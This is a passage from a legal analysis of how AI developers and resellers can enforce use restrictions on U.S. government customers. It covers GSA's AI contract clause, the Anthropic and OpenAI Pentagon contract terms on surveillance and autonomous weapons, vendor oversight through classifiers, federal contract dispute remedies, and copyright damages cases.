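The draft made the company contracting with GSA responsible for its AI supplier's compliance and required that company to grant the licence to the government. A reseller whose own agreement with the developer banned monitoring would have been granting rights it did not have. It would have needed to persuade the developer to drop the ban or risk breaching one of its two contracts. However, the draft allowed an agency and a contractor to agree to change the licence for a particular order.

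Contractors objected, and GSA left the clause out of the schedule contract update that was originally meant to include it. Letson, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) reported in *GSA's Proposed AI Clause* that the agency extended the comment period to 3 April and would consider the clause for a later update.

GSA published a revision on 17 June that dropped both the any-lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals. The new licence was still irrevocable, but it was "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order, as quoted in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*. It also covered only the model's commercially available features, unless the parties specified otherwise. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists the narrower licence among the revision's key protections for contractors.

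Under the June wording, an order's description of the work could itself restrict use. If the agency ordered a model to sort complaints, bulk monitoring would fall outside the licence even if the developer had never banned it. If the order covered analysis of residents' communications in general, the licence might include bulk monitoring, and a developer's ban on it could then conflict with the clause. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) advised contractors to check their suppliers' agreements for conflicts with the clause's requirements, because such conflicts would be resolved in the government's favour.

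The revision was less favourable to vendors in other ways. The March draft covered only GSA's schedule contracts, but the June version applied to all GSA contracts in which a language model processes government data, except for models embedded in common products and incidental uses. An agency and contractor now needed the contracting officer's written authorisation to agree a change to the licence for a single order. Contractors also had to "ensure" compliance with a requirement that models be truthful and politically neutral, whereas the March draft had required only commercial efforts. Pullin and colleagues warned that this change could cause trouble for contractors whose AI suppliers apply built-in content policies, and advised those contractors to record relevant requests that the models declined. An agency could no longer demand that a model ignore its maker's policies, but it might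 still complain that a refusal was biased.

When comments closed in August, Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others were still concerned about issues including the neutrality rules and the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA took up some of the comments and issued its AI policy for new contracts on 1 October. It used a deviation so that contracting officers could apply the policy immediately, before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Wiley announced the clause's wording in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. For a contract made under the October policy, the licence and ranking in the issued clause, not those in the two earlier drafts, determine what happens to a vendor's restriction.

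Older schedule contracts have to be amended separately, because the Christian doctrine does not let a later regulation change them. In July, Pullin and colleagues expected GSA to add the clause to these contracts through a mass modification, an amendment that GSA asks all its schedule contractors to accept. In the invented example, GSA would send the amendment to the reseller. By accepting it, the reseller could give the government wider rights than the developer's licence allows, without the developer's signature.

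## What the restriction forbids and how a breach would be detected

Even when a use restriction is a valid part of the contract, a vendor that alleges a breach must show that the government did what the restriction forbids. The wording largely determines how hard that is. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both negotiated with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic asked for bans that would apply even to lawful uses, while OpenAI accepted a contract that allows all lawful purposes and defines its limits by reference to existing law and policy.

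### The bans Anthropic sought

Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. By January 2026 it allowed many other sensitive uses, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic wanted to keep the two bans as exceptions to the Pentagon's clause allowing all lawful uses.

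To prove a breach of such a ban, Anthropic would have to show that the department used Claude in the forbidden way, but not that the department broke any law. A government lawyer's opinion that the surveillance was legal would be no defence. The two sides could still disagree about how many people an agency must watch before surveillance becomes "mass", or how much a human must do before a weapon stops being autonomous.

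Emails released in Anthropic's litigation show why the Pentagon objected to the proposed limits. Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, called them "just not workable" and rejected any distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). Amodei replied that American law permits some domestic surveillance, so a lawful-use standard would not prohibit it. He thought the Pentagon's draft would "completely remove our redlines".

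The Pentagon and Anthropic were closer to agreement by 27 February, the deadline Hegseth had set. According to The Decoder, which drew on reports in the Atlantic and the New York Times, the Pentagon had qualified its promises in earlier drafts with phrases such as "as appropriate", and that morning it was ready to remove them. By the afternoon the remaining obstacle was Michael's request for permission to collect and process commercial data about Americans in bulk. The two sides kept exchanging drafts even after Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion. On 4 March Michael read Anthropic's latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

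### OpenAI's published terms

OpenAI published the main terms of its own agreement on 28 February. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", as long as each use complies with the law, the military's "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". It may not let the system independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires ...", or make other high-stakes decisions that the same rules reserve for a person.

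The surveillance terms similarly require intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, and with several statutes, orders and directives, including the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The contract rules out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". It also rules out use for domestic law enforcement, except where the law allows the military to take part. As Tillipman noted in Washington Technology, these terms do not on their face give OpenAI a free-standing right to prohibit a lawful use.

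The original terms mentioned only "private information". That would have left the department free to analyse location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers, according to Axios' *Scoop*. After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Michael to rework the contract, and on 2 March the company published two more sentences. One opens with "Consistent with applicable laws" and bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of American citizens and other U.S. persons. The other states that the department understands this restriction to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through the purchase or use of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

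The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. When Axios reported the amendment, the parties had agreed on the language but had not signed it.

### "Consistent with applicable laws"

The opening words of the amendment may simply describe the ban as consistent with the law, in which case OpenAI would have to prove only that the department intentionally used the system for domestic surveillance. Or they may limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal, in which case OpenAI would also have to prove a violation of the Fourth Amendment, FISA or some other law. Tillipman thinks the structure of the published terms favours the second, narrower reading.

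The difference matters most for data about Americans that agencies can lawfully buy. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that using AI to analyse such data in bulk may amount to mass surveillance. If the ban covers only illegal surveillance, it may not cover this analysis.

OpenAI's best argument that the ban goes beyond existing law is the amendment's reference to commercially acquired information. Courts generally try to give every part of a contract some effect, and this reference would have little effect if the ban covered only what the law already prohibits. But in that sentence the department states what it "understands" and makes no promise, so it could argue that the sentence only explains the ban and adds no separate duty.

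Whichever reading is right, the Pentagon interprets the term first. Its lawyers decide whether a planned use is lawful, and the use can then begin. Tillipman expects any dispute to end months or years after the contested use. OpenAI may not know what legal reasoning it has to challenge. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, notes that the executive branch has never published its explanation of how buying Americans' data complies with the Fourth Amendment. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that electronic location tracking required a warrant, but no independent court has decided whether the purchases are legal. OpenAI might therefore have to win that constitutional argument to prove a breach.

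A contract term that repeats the law can still give a vendor a remedy. OpenAI generally could not sue over a violation of other people's Fourth Amendment rights but, as Tillipman's Washington Technology article points out, the company could treat the same conduct as a breach of its own contract.

### "Intentionally"

Because the amendment covers only intentional surveillance, OpenAI would have to prove the department's intent as well as its actions. Intelligence agencies often describe the collection of Americans' data as incidental, meaning they expected to get it while looking for something else. Laperruque gives the example of U.S. Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% were Americans, the military obtained sensitive records on nearly a million Americans, arguably without "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance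 of them.

According to Laperruque, the government has also long held a narrow definition of surveillance, which covers collecting data but not later searching data it already holds. The amendment's mention of the "use" of purchased information suggests that searches count as surveillance. However, the laws named in the contract do not generally define "tracking" or "monitoring", and OpenAI has not indicated that the contract does.

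Suppose the licence in the invented example had banned only intentional bulk monitoring of residents' messages. The agency could run every message through the model to look for a foreign fraud ring and call the residents' messages incidental. The reseller would then need evidence of the agency's real purpose, and that evidence would mostly be in the agency's instructions and emails. The official who describes the task would be the first to decide whether the restriction applies.

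Tillipman suggests defining domestic surveillance to include incidental results that the user could foresee, or requiring special procedures whenever such results appear. The published terms do neither. The question also affects other companies, because on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, for AI on its classified networks. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked whether those agreements allow "incidental, non-targeted surveillance".

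### Directive 3000.09 and the law at signing

OpenAI's weapons term depends heavily on the Pentagon's own policy, because no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war, as Warren's letter notes. The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

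*All Lawful Use* (2026), a guest post by anonymous writers on the blog Astral Codex Ten, objects that the directive does not define "appropriate". The government itself says the word's meaning can vary with the weapon and the situation. To show a breach, OpenAI would have to prove that law or policy required human control over a particular weapon and that the model directed the weapon without that control. The department would interpret the directive first and could conclude that the appropriate level of judgment for that weapon does not require a person to approve each attack.

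The department can also rewrite the directive. OpenAI says this would not loosen its contract, because the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". If so, the old standards would still apply to OpenAI's system if the department relaxed its weapons policy or Congress loosened FISA, and the contract would then restrict the government more than the law does. The department would be the first to decide which version of a rule applies, and OpenAI would have to prove that the contract adopted the earlier version and that the disputed use violated it.

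The published wording only partly supports this claim. The contract cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but in a sentence about testing AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. The sentence on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. The department could therefore argue that only the testing requirement is fixed and that a new policy on human control would apply immediately. The contract's permission to use the system "for all lawful purposes" has no date either.

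Tillipman's Washington Technology article explains that a contract can fix the law at a certain time by adopting it "as in effect on" a given date. OpenAI has not published any such wording. According to *All Lawful Use*, the company's head of national security partnerships said OpenAI meant the law as it stood at signing. The post calls that a highly non-standard interpretation, and a national security law expert consulted for the post agreed. OpenAI's private intention would help it little in court unless the department shared it or the contract expressed it. In July Warren asked Hegseth whether he planned to modify the directive and whether OpenAI's contract language had changed since February.

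### The arguments over OpenAI's approach

OpenAI argues that the Pentagon already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use the system for it, so the contract only needed to make this explicit. It also thinks AI companies should work closely with the democratic process. Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." The company contends its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's because it combines the contract with technical controls and its own staff. The approach also produced a signed agreement, which Tillipman thinks the government accepted because the approach removed the risk that a vendor would disable the system during an operation.

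Critics doubt that the Pentagon would have accepted the same restrictions it had just rejected from Anthropic. Laperruque infers from Hegseth's position that the government considers some mass domestic surveillance lawful. He argues that existing law has permitted very large programmes before, including a decade of nationwide collection of Americans' phone records under FISA. He considers the exclusion of intelligence agencies meaningful, but asks whether they could still get access through a joint task force or by having another part of the department run a task for them.

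The critics were judging extracts, and the rest of the contract could strengthen or weaken the published limits. The March amendment brought OpenAI's surveillance terms closer to what Anthropic wanted because it mentions purchased data, which Anthropic and the Pentagon still disagreed about on 27 February. The main remaining differences are the reference to applicable law and the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". The companies' terms differ more on weapons. Anthropic's ban would have applied even if Pentagon policy allowed a fully autonomous weapon, but OpenAI's published contract term would not.

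### What Anthropic could see

A vendor can argue about any of these words only if it learns of a suspicious use. When Avue suspected the FDA of misusing its software, it could at least examine the agency's account activity. Anthropic had no comparable records for Claude Gov. It could not see the risk scores the software recorded, and the district court found that it also could not see users' prompts. Its role in deployment was limited to supplying the model to the department or a main contractor.

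Anthropic also could not intervene if it learned of a breach some other way. It could not alter or shut down a deployed model, and the model would not change by itself. Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers would test before approving it.

The Pentagon had justified excluding Anthropic partly by claiming that the company could tamper with Claude during a military operation. Anthropic therefore had a strong interest in proving that it lacked the access to do so, and the government did not rebut its evidence. But the same evidence shows that Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon was following the usage policy.

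Anthropic therefore had to rely on information from other people, such as employees of a partner company, government whistleblowers or journalists. Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. He said he did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

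Asking questions can also damage the relationship with the customer. An Anthropic executive commented to a military software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. In his memorandum on the company's exclusion, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology", which he treated as a sign of increased risk. The record did not show whether the executive was concerned about law, ethics or the model's performance. Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the use, and Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object to it. A vendor without access to usage records may have few ways to detect a breach besides asking such questions.

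### What OpenAI can see

OpenAI says it has much better access, because its cloud-only deployment lets it run and update its own classifiers and "independently verify" that the department stays within the limits. Its security-cleared staff include engineers who help the government use the system, as well as safety researchers.

The contract records support part of this account. The Intercept sued for Pentagon AI contracts under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February provides for company engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations. It also has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of its text. That section could give OpenAI strong rights to inspect how its AI is used, or give the department control over that oversight.

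The documents released for xAI and Google had no such section. This is weak evidence that the companies differ, because The Intercept was still waiting for the agreements covering their classified work.

OpenAI's classifiers can examine the model's inputs and outputs, but the text alone may not reveal a breach. A classifier would have particular trouble telling whether surveillance was intentional. OpenAI staff with security clearances could supply some of the missing context if the department let them see enough of the work, but the expert consulted for *All Lawful Use* doubted that it would give them a meaningful role in sensitive cases. Staff who saw a breach might also be unable to share classified evidence with colleagues or lawyers who lacked clearance.

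OpenAI also claims that cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons would need the model on board. *All Lawful Use* counters that a cloud-based AI could steer a weapon remotely, much as a human pilot steers a drone. The objection seems sound for any weapon with a reliable data link. Cloud deployment would still help OpenAI detect such a use, because the commands would come from a system the company monitors.

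### When a classifier blocks a lawful use

OpenAI's safety software may also block something the contract allows. Suppose the department asks the model to analyse a large set of purchased records, and the department's lawyers conclude that the work is lawful and any data about Americans is incidental. OpenAI's classifier flags the request as domestic surveillance and stops it. The department could cite its right to use the system "for all lawful purposes", and OpenAI the "full discretion" it says it has over its safety software. Tillipman asked which provision would prevail, and the published terms do not settle this.

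OpenAI could argue that its classifiers are among the "safety and oversight protocols" with which the contract requires every use to be consistent. The department could answer that a classifier OpenAI updated last week is not "well-established", or that the same sentence also includes "operational requirements", which the military determines. OpenAI would have the stronger case if the unpublished terms expressly gave it final control over the classifiers. If those terms gave the department a right to override a block, OpenAI could be in breach for refusing a lawful request.

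The Pentagon wanted as few refusals as possible. Hegseth's January memorandum objected to usage policy constraints, and Tillipman reads that objection as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a contract document that the government released to the outlet described the models OpenAI was to deliver as designed for national security and having "minimal refusal rates".

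OpenAI denies that it ever agreed to this language, saying that the department proposed it in a draft and removed it after the company objected. The evidence on whether the released document was a draft is conflicting. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. However, a separate paper shows that both sides signed an expanded version of the amendment, under the same number, on 6 February. A government lawyer first confirmed that the released document was the signed version, withdrew that confirmation within hours, and later said that it was not the final text.

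The Pentagon says the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI. The 27 February agreement has a section with the same heading as the one that contained the phrase, but the government redacted that section's text. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the language, which is good evidence of what the Pentagon asked for but does not establish what OpenAI accepted.

While such a dispute continued, OpenAI would have a practical advantage that Anthropic lacked. Anthropic's policy could not stop a use of Claude Gov, so the Pentagon could act on its own interpretation and leave the company to complain afterwards. If OpenAI's classifier blocks a request, the department has to complain, and the request stays blocked until OpenAI changes the software or the department forces it to. Altman told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company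 "even if our safety stack annoys them", and predicted that at least one competitor, probably xAI, would offer to do whatever the government wanted. The government may also treat such control as a reason to exclude a vendor, and the D.C. Circuit has accepted that limits built into a model can be a security risk.

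## How a vendor brings a claim and what it can win

A vendor that cannot block a forbidden use with its own software has to seek a remedy, usually starting with the agency it is accusing. The Contract Disputes Act sets out the steps for most federal procurement contracts, and a vendor can lose a good claim by getting one of them wrong.

### From the contracting officer to a judge

The contractor begins by sending the contracting officer a written claim, which the FAR defines as a demand, made as a matter of right, for a definite sum of money, the interpretation or adjustment of contract terms, or other relief connected with the contract. A letter that merely reminds the agency of the licence probably doesn't qualify.

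Under the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts*, a vendor has six years to submit a claim after it arises. If the vendor asks for more than $100,000, it must certify that it makes the claim in good faith, that its supporting data are accurate and complete as far as it knows, that the amount is what it believes the government owes, and that the person signing has authority to do so. A vendor that cannot see how the agency used its model should be careful about what it claims. If it cannot support part of a claim because of its own fraud or misrepresentation, it owes the government an amount equal to that part, plus the cost of reviewing it.

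A contractor with a claim of $100,000 or less can require the contracting officer to decide it within 60 days. For a larger claim, the officer has 60 days to decide or say when a decision will come. If the officer misses the deadline, the law treats the claim as denied, so an agency cannot block a lawsuit by staying silent.

Under the same title of the Code, the officer's decision becomes final unless the contractor appeals to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sues in the Court of Federal Claims within 12 months. The Armed Services Board hears Pentagon disputes, and the Civilian Board, which heard Avue's case, covers most other agencies. The court considers the claim afresh, without deferring to the officer's decision.

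The Federal Circuit hears appeals from both the boards and the court, but it rules on few disputes under the Act. In *2018 Government Contract Law Decisions of the Federal Circuit*, Swan and Pham counted 13 precedential opinions on government contracts that year, four of which concerned such disputes. A vendor with a novel claim about a use restriction may find little precedent for or against it.

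In the invented example, even if the reseller had filed a complete claim on the first day of the monitoring, the contracting officer could have taken 60 of the roughly 90 days and then announced a later decision date. During that time, the standard disputes clause, which Trope discusses in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, would have required the reseller to keep supplying the model.

A vendor can lose a contract claim by not saying how much it is owed, as a software developer did in *HEALTHeSTATE, LLC v. United States* (2026). The company accused the government of exceeding its licence to software that became the base of an Army system for veterinary records. In a 2015 letter, it asked the government to compensate it for using the code since the previous May, but did not name a figure. It later offered four ways to calculate one, including a range of 25% to 50% of the value of certain contracts.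 The Federal Circuit held that a contracting officer could not have settled such an open-ended demand. The contract claim also failed because the licence was hidden in the software's code and no official with authority to bind the government had seen it.

A vendor complaining of misuse must therefore either claim a specific sum for a loss that may be very hard to measure or ask for something other than money.

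### Disputes under an other transaction agreement

The Contract Disputes Act covers contracts for the procurement of goods, services and construction work, but not other transaction agreements such as Anthropic's. Tillipman explains that the parties to such an agreement may copy the Act's procedure or write their own, but need not do either.

A vendor with enough bargaining power could negotiate a better procedure than the Act provides, such as a requirement that the department suspend a disputed use while senior officials from both sides review it. The use would then stop within days, whereas the Act gives the contracting officer two months to respond. But the agreement cannot give a court powers that Congress has withheld, so the vendor would still depend on officials to honour the suspension.

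If the agreement has no disputes procedure, the vendor can still sue for money under the Tucker Act. It would have to prove that the agreement was a contract with an authorised official and that the breach caused a loss.

Outsiders often can't tell which procedure applies. Tillipman noted that when OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal in February 2026, it used the words "agreement", "contract" and "deal" but did not identify the legal form.

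### Why a court is unlikely to order the agency to stop

The vendor would often prefer an injunction against the forbidden use to any payment. But the court that hears federal contract claims generally cannot issue injunctions, and the vendor generally cannot bring such a claim in a court that can.

#### The Court of Federal Claims

In 2021 the Department of Veterans Affairs terminated a contractor's heating and air-conditioning job at a centre in Florida. The contractor asked the Court of Federal Claims to stop the department from giving the remaining work to someone else. Judge Solomson refused in *Sergent's Mechanical Systems, Inc. v. United States* (2021), writing that the question was "not a close call". He accused the contractor of mixing the Tucker Act's provisions together in the hope of creating a right to equitable relief. The contractor later lost its challenge to the termination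 too, according to Bloomberg Government's *VA Properly Ended Mechanical Contract for Delays, Court Rules* (2026).

The judge identified three situations in which the court can do more than award money:

- In a bid protest, where a company challenges the way an agency is awarding a contract, the court can issue an injunction.
- Alongside a money judgment, it can make a few specific orders, such as correcting an official record.
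- In some nonmonetary disputes under the Contract Disputes Act, it can give a final judgment, but it cannot issue a preliminary injunction while the case is pending.

Under these rules, a company seeking a contract has stronger remedies than one that already has a contract. A vendor might be able to protest a solicitation that demands a term allowing any lawful use, and the court could halt the purchase if the demand were unlawful. The same court could not halt a use that breached a restriction in a contract the agency had already signed.

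#### The district courts and the *Megapulse* test

Federal district courts can issue injunctions against agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act unless another statute expressly or impliedly forbids it. The D.C. Circuit has long held that the Tucker Act impliedly forbids district courts from enforcing government contracts by injunction.

To keep plaintiffs from avoiding that rule by simply leaving the word "contract" out of their complaints, the D.C. Circuit told courts in *Megapulse, Inc. v. Lewis* (1982) to look at the source of the rights the plaintiff relies on and the type of relief it wants. Megapulse had developed radio-navigation equipment under contracts with the Coast Guard, and it sued to stop the agency from releasing its technical data. The court let the case continue in district court because the company relied on its property rights in the data and on the law protecting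 trade secrets, and was not asking for damages or for performance of a contractual promise.

The reseller in the invented example would probably fail this test. Its right to object to bulk monitoring comes from the contract, and an order to stop the monitoring would only make the agency do what the contract requires. The developer's lack of a contract with the agency does not help it, because its objection also rests on a licence rather than a statute. Anthropic was able to sue in district court in 2026 because it challenged its exclusion under the Constitution and federal statutes.

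Two Supreme Court orders from 2025 make a district court injunction less likely. The first, *Department of Education v. California*, concerned the Education Department's terminated grants. The second, *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, came that August, after a district court had set aside both the agency's terminations of research grants and the internal guidance behind them. The Supreme Court voted 5–4 to put the ruling on the terminations on hold, because claims about the grants probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. A different 5–4 majority, which also included Justice Barrett, left the ruling on the guidance in place.

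A vendor that wants to stop a forbidden use can distinguish *California* because that case concerned payment. The *NIH* order is harder to distinguish because the Court said the district court lacked power to hear claims "based on" the grants, as well as to order payment. Both orders were preliminary, so the argument remains open, but a vendor suing in Washington, D.C., would also have to overcome *Megapulse*.

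The *NIH* order suggests that a vendor might still sue in district court to challenge an agency's general policy of ignoring vendors' restrictions, if the policy violated a statute. The vendor could not use the same lawsuit to enforce its own contract.

### A declaration of what the contract means

The nearest substitute for an injunction is a declaration, a ruling that states the parties' rights without ordering anyone to act. The FAR's definition of a claim includes the interpretation of contract terms, so a contractor can ask the contracting officer what a restriction covers without naming a sum of money. If it disagrees with the answer, it can take the question to a board or the Court of Federal Claims.

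The Federal Circuit approved this use of declarations in *Alliant Techsystems, Inc. v. United States* (1999), where a contractor disputed whether the Army had validly exercised an option for more work. A court may refuse to issue a declaration it has the power to grant. It considers whether the dispute is live, whether a declaration would resolve it, and whether ordinary remedies such as damages would be enough. The *Alliant* court explained, in a passage the Court of Federal Claims quoted in *Sergent's*, that this discretion lets judges limit their interventions during a contract to fundamental questions of interpretation and issues that especially need early resolution.

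A dispute about a use restriction could meet that standard well. For example, whether the ban on bulk monitoring covers messages the agency calls incidental is a question of interpretation, and the answer determines what the agency may do for the rest of the contract. The reseller could also point out that damages would be a poor remedy because it has been paid in full.

The reseller has a better case for a declaration that the monitoring is a breach if it asks while the monitoring continues, or while the agency still claims a right to resume it. In *Securiforce International America, LLC v. United States* (2018), a company with a contract to deliver fuel in Iraq sought a declaration that the government had wrongly terminated part of the contract. The Federal Circuit held that the only significant consequence of such a ruling would be money, so the company should have submitted a monetary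 claim for a stated sum. The government can make the same objection if the reseller waits until the monitoring has ended.

The reseller could win a declaration only with the final judgment, and the agency's one-year order could expire before then. A declaration also wouldn't command the agency to stop, though an agency that continued after losing would be in a weak position in any later dispute.

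The option is also largely limited to contracts under the Contract Disputes Act, because the statute gives the Court of Federal Claims power over nonmonetary disputes with contractors who sue under that Act. A vendor with an other transaction agreement therefore can't use this option, and would normally have to raise its question about the contract's meaning as part of a claim for money.

### What a fully paid vendor has lost

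In the invented example, the agency would have paid the same $3 million if it had obeyed the restriction and used the model only to sort complaints, so the reseller has lost nothing. The Federal Circuit requires a claimant to prove four things to recover, including damages caused by the breach.

The reseller could try to show that the agency took something it had not paid for. Suppose the agency pays $12 million a year, and the developer offers other customers a licence that permits bulk monitoring for $18 million. Three months of the wider licence would cost $4.5 million, and the agency paid $3 million, so the reseller could claim the $1.5 million difference. But if the developer refuses to permit monitoring at any price, there is no wider licence to compare, and the firmer its refusal, the harder it is to prove what the permission would be worth.

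Extra running costs are easier to prove. If the monitoring used $200,000 of computing that the parties had not expected when they set a flat fee, the reseller could claim that amount, provided it or the developer bore the cost. If the agency pays by volume, it has already paid for the extra use.

The developer may care most about its reputation. Other customers might leave if they learned that an agency had used its model to read residents' messages. To recover that loss through the reseller, the developer would have to show that customers left because of the breach and that the parties could have foreseen this when they made the contract. It would also need a reliable estimate of the loss. Courts are wary of such claims, and the customers might say they left because the developer worked with the government at all.

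The most obvious harm was the residents' loss of privacy, which the reseller did not itself suffer. A court might award the reseller a token sum for the breach, but that would not come close to covering its lawyers' fees.

### *Bitmanagement v. United States*

A developer may do better to sue for copyright infringement, because a copyright owner can sue the government without a contract. Bitmanagement Software, a small German company, did this after the US Navy installed its program on hundreds of thousands of computers. It proved infringement but recovered less than 0.2% of what it asked for.

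#### The installations and the lawsuit

Bitmanagement's program, BS Contact Geo, displays three-dimensional models of places. The Navy used it with its own platform, SPIDERS 3D, to view bases and other facilities. According to the Federal Circuit's *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2021), the Navy bought 119 copies between 2006 and 2012 through a reseller, Planet 9, for a total of $36,480. The written licences let the Navy install each copy on a single computer.

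The Navy found individual licences hard to manage. In 2011 it proposed to install Bitmanagement's program more widely and control its use with Flexera, a tracking program that limits how many people can use software at once. The Navy told Bitmanagement that the tracking data would also help justify buying more licences. The company's financial officer replied, "That is our understanding as well." The two sides exchanged drafts of a formal agreement but never signed one.

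The Navy began installing the program across its internal network in July 2013 and eventually put it on more than 429,000 computers. But Flexera did not monitor the part of the program that ran in a web browser, so it did not limit the number of users as planned. The Navy bought no more licences, and Bitmanagement sued in July 2016.

The trial court ruled for the Navy in 2019. It found that Bitmanagement had known about the plan for mass installation, helped with it and responded warmly to progress reports, and that this conduct created an implied licence to make the copies. In 2021 the Federal Circuit accepted that the implied licence existed, but held that the Navy had infringed the copyright anyway because it had not used Flexera to track the copies, as the licence required.

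The government argued that Bitmanagement had failed to supply software that worked properly with Flexera. The court answered that only the Navy could check whether it did before making the copies, and that if the condition was impossible to meet, the Navy could not lawfully have copied the program at all. Judge Newman agreed that the Navy had infringed but found no implied licence. She wrote that Bitmanagement had hoped for wide installation, but not for free.

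#### Promises and conditions

The case depended on the difference between a covenant, which is a promise in a licence, and a condition, which limits the permission to use the software. A customer that breaks a covenant still has that permission, so the owner can sue only for breach of contract. If the customer does not meet a condition, the copying is unlicensed and the owner can sue for infringement.

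Courts presume that a term is a promise unless the parties clearly meant it as a condition. Payment is usually a promise, because a customer can pay after it starts using the software. The Federal Circuit thought the requirement to track copies with Flexera was a condition, because tracking had to work from the moment of copying. Without tracking, Bitmanagement had no sensible reason to let the Navy make unlimited free copies.

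A use restriction can be written as a promise or as a condition. "The customer shall not use the model for bulk monitoring" reads like a promise. "This licence applies only while the customer does not use the model for bulk monitoring" reads much more like a condition. A developer that wants the option of a copyright claim should use the second wording and make sure it also appears in the government's contract.

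#### From $85.9 million to $154,400

Bitmanagement asked for $200 for each of the 429,567 copies, or $85,913,400. The trial court awarded $154,400, and the Federal Circuit upheld that figure in its second *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* ruling (2025).

The trial court had imagined a negotiation in 2013, just before the infringement began, and asked what licence the two sides would have agreed on. It decided that the Navy would have paid mainly for use, not for every copy. The court found from the available usage logs that the Navy needed 597 more individual licences at $200 each, or $119,400. It added 100 floating licences, which allow a set number of people to use the program at once, at $350 each, or $35,000.

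Bitmanagement would have been in a weak position in that negotiation. Its revenue was falling by about half each year, it sold only a few licences a year, and potential customers were considering a free alternative. The evidence of use came from the Navy, which had no logs for the first year and had not tracked any use outside SPIDERS 3D. For the first year, the court used the highest annual figure it had, 224 users.

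Bitmanagement's strategy further weakened its claim for damages. The company insisted on payment for every copy and called no witnesses when the court reopened the evidence on damages. The trial judge found it appealing to argue that the Navy had benefited from having the program available on so many computers, but Bitmanagement never estimated what that convenience was worth.

Another developer recently faced the same method on a larger scale. In 2013 4DD licensed its TETRA software to the Pentagon for use on 64 processor cores, with 50 licences for individual users. The licence allowed only one backup copy. TETRA's built-in tools for detecting copying posed a security risk, so the government monitored its own compliance instead. Its contractor made thousands of unauthorised copies. While the Pentagon was negotiating to pay about $1.7 million for the extra copies it admitted, an official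 ordered the deletion of others it had not disclosed. A court later ordered the government to pay about $1.1 million in sanctions for destroying evidence.

The software developer 4DD sought more than $5 billion from the government for infringement, and the trial court awarded $12.7 million. In *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2026), the Federal Circuit held that the trial judge could use an imagined negotiation to set damages even though the parties had agreed real prices. But it sent the case back because the judge had counted against 4DD the project's later cancellation, which nobody could have foreseen in 2013. Wiley's *Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Software Infringement Award Against Government* (2026) says this correction could meaningfully increase the award. 4DD has asked the court to reconsider the use of an imagined negotiation, according to Mealey's *Software Makers* (2026).

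This method fits a use restriction badly because it assumes that the developer would have sold permission at some price, when the developer's complaint is that it would not have sold permission at all. The statute behind both cases also makes a suit for compensation the only remedy for government infringement, so a court cannot order the agency to stop. The Federal Circuit has called what the government takes "essentially a compulsory, non-exclusive license". Under *4DD*, a court also cannot increase the payment to punish deliberate infringement. Under copyright law, an agency that ignores a restriction can therefore keep using the software and pay a court-set price afterwards.

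#### Models on the vendor's cloud

Even that limited remedy is available only if the vendor's software has been copied. The Navy put Bitmanagement's program on its own computers, and 4DD's software was copied onto systems belonging to the government and its contractor. An agency that only sends messages to a model on the developer's servers may breach every condition in the licence without infringing the developer's copyright.

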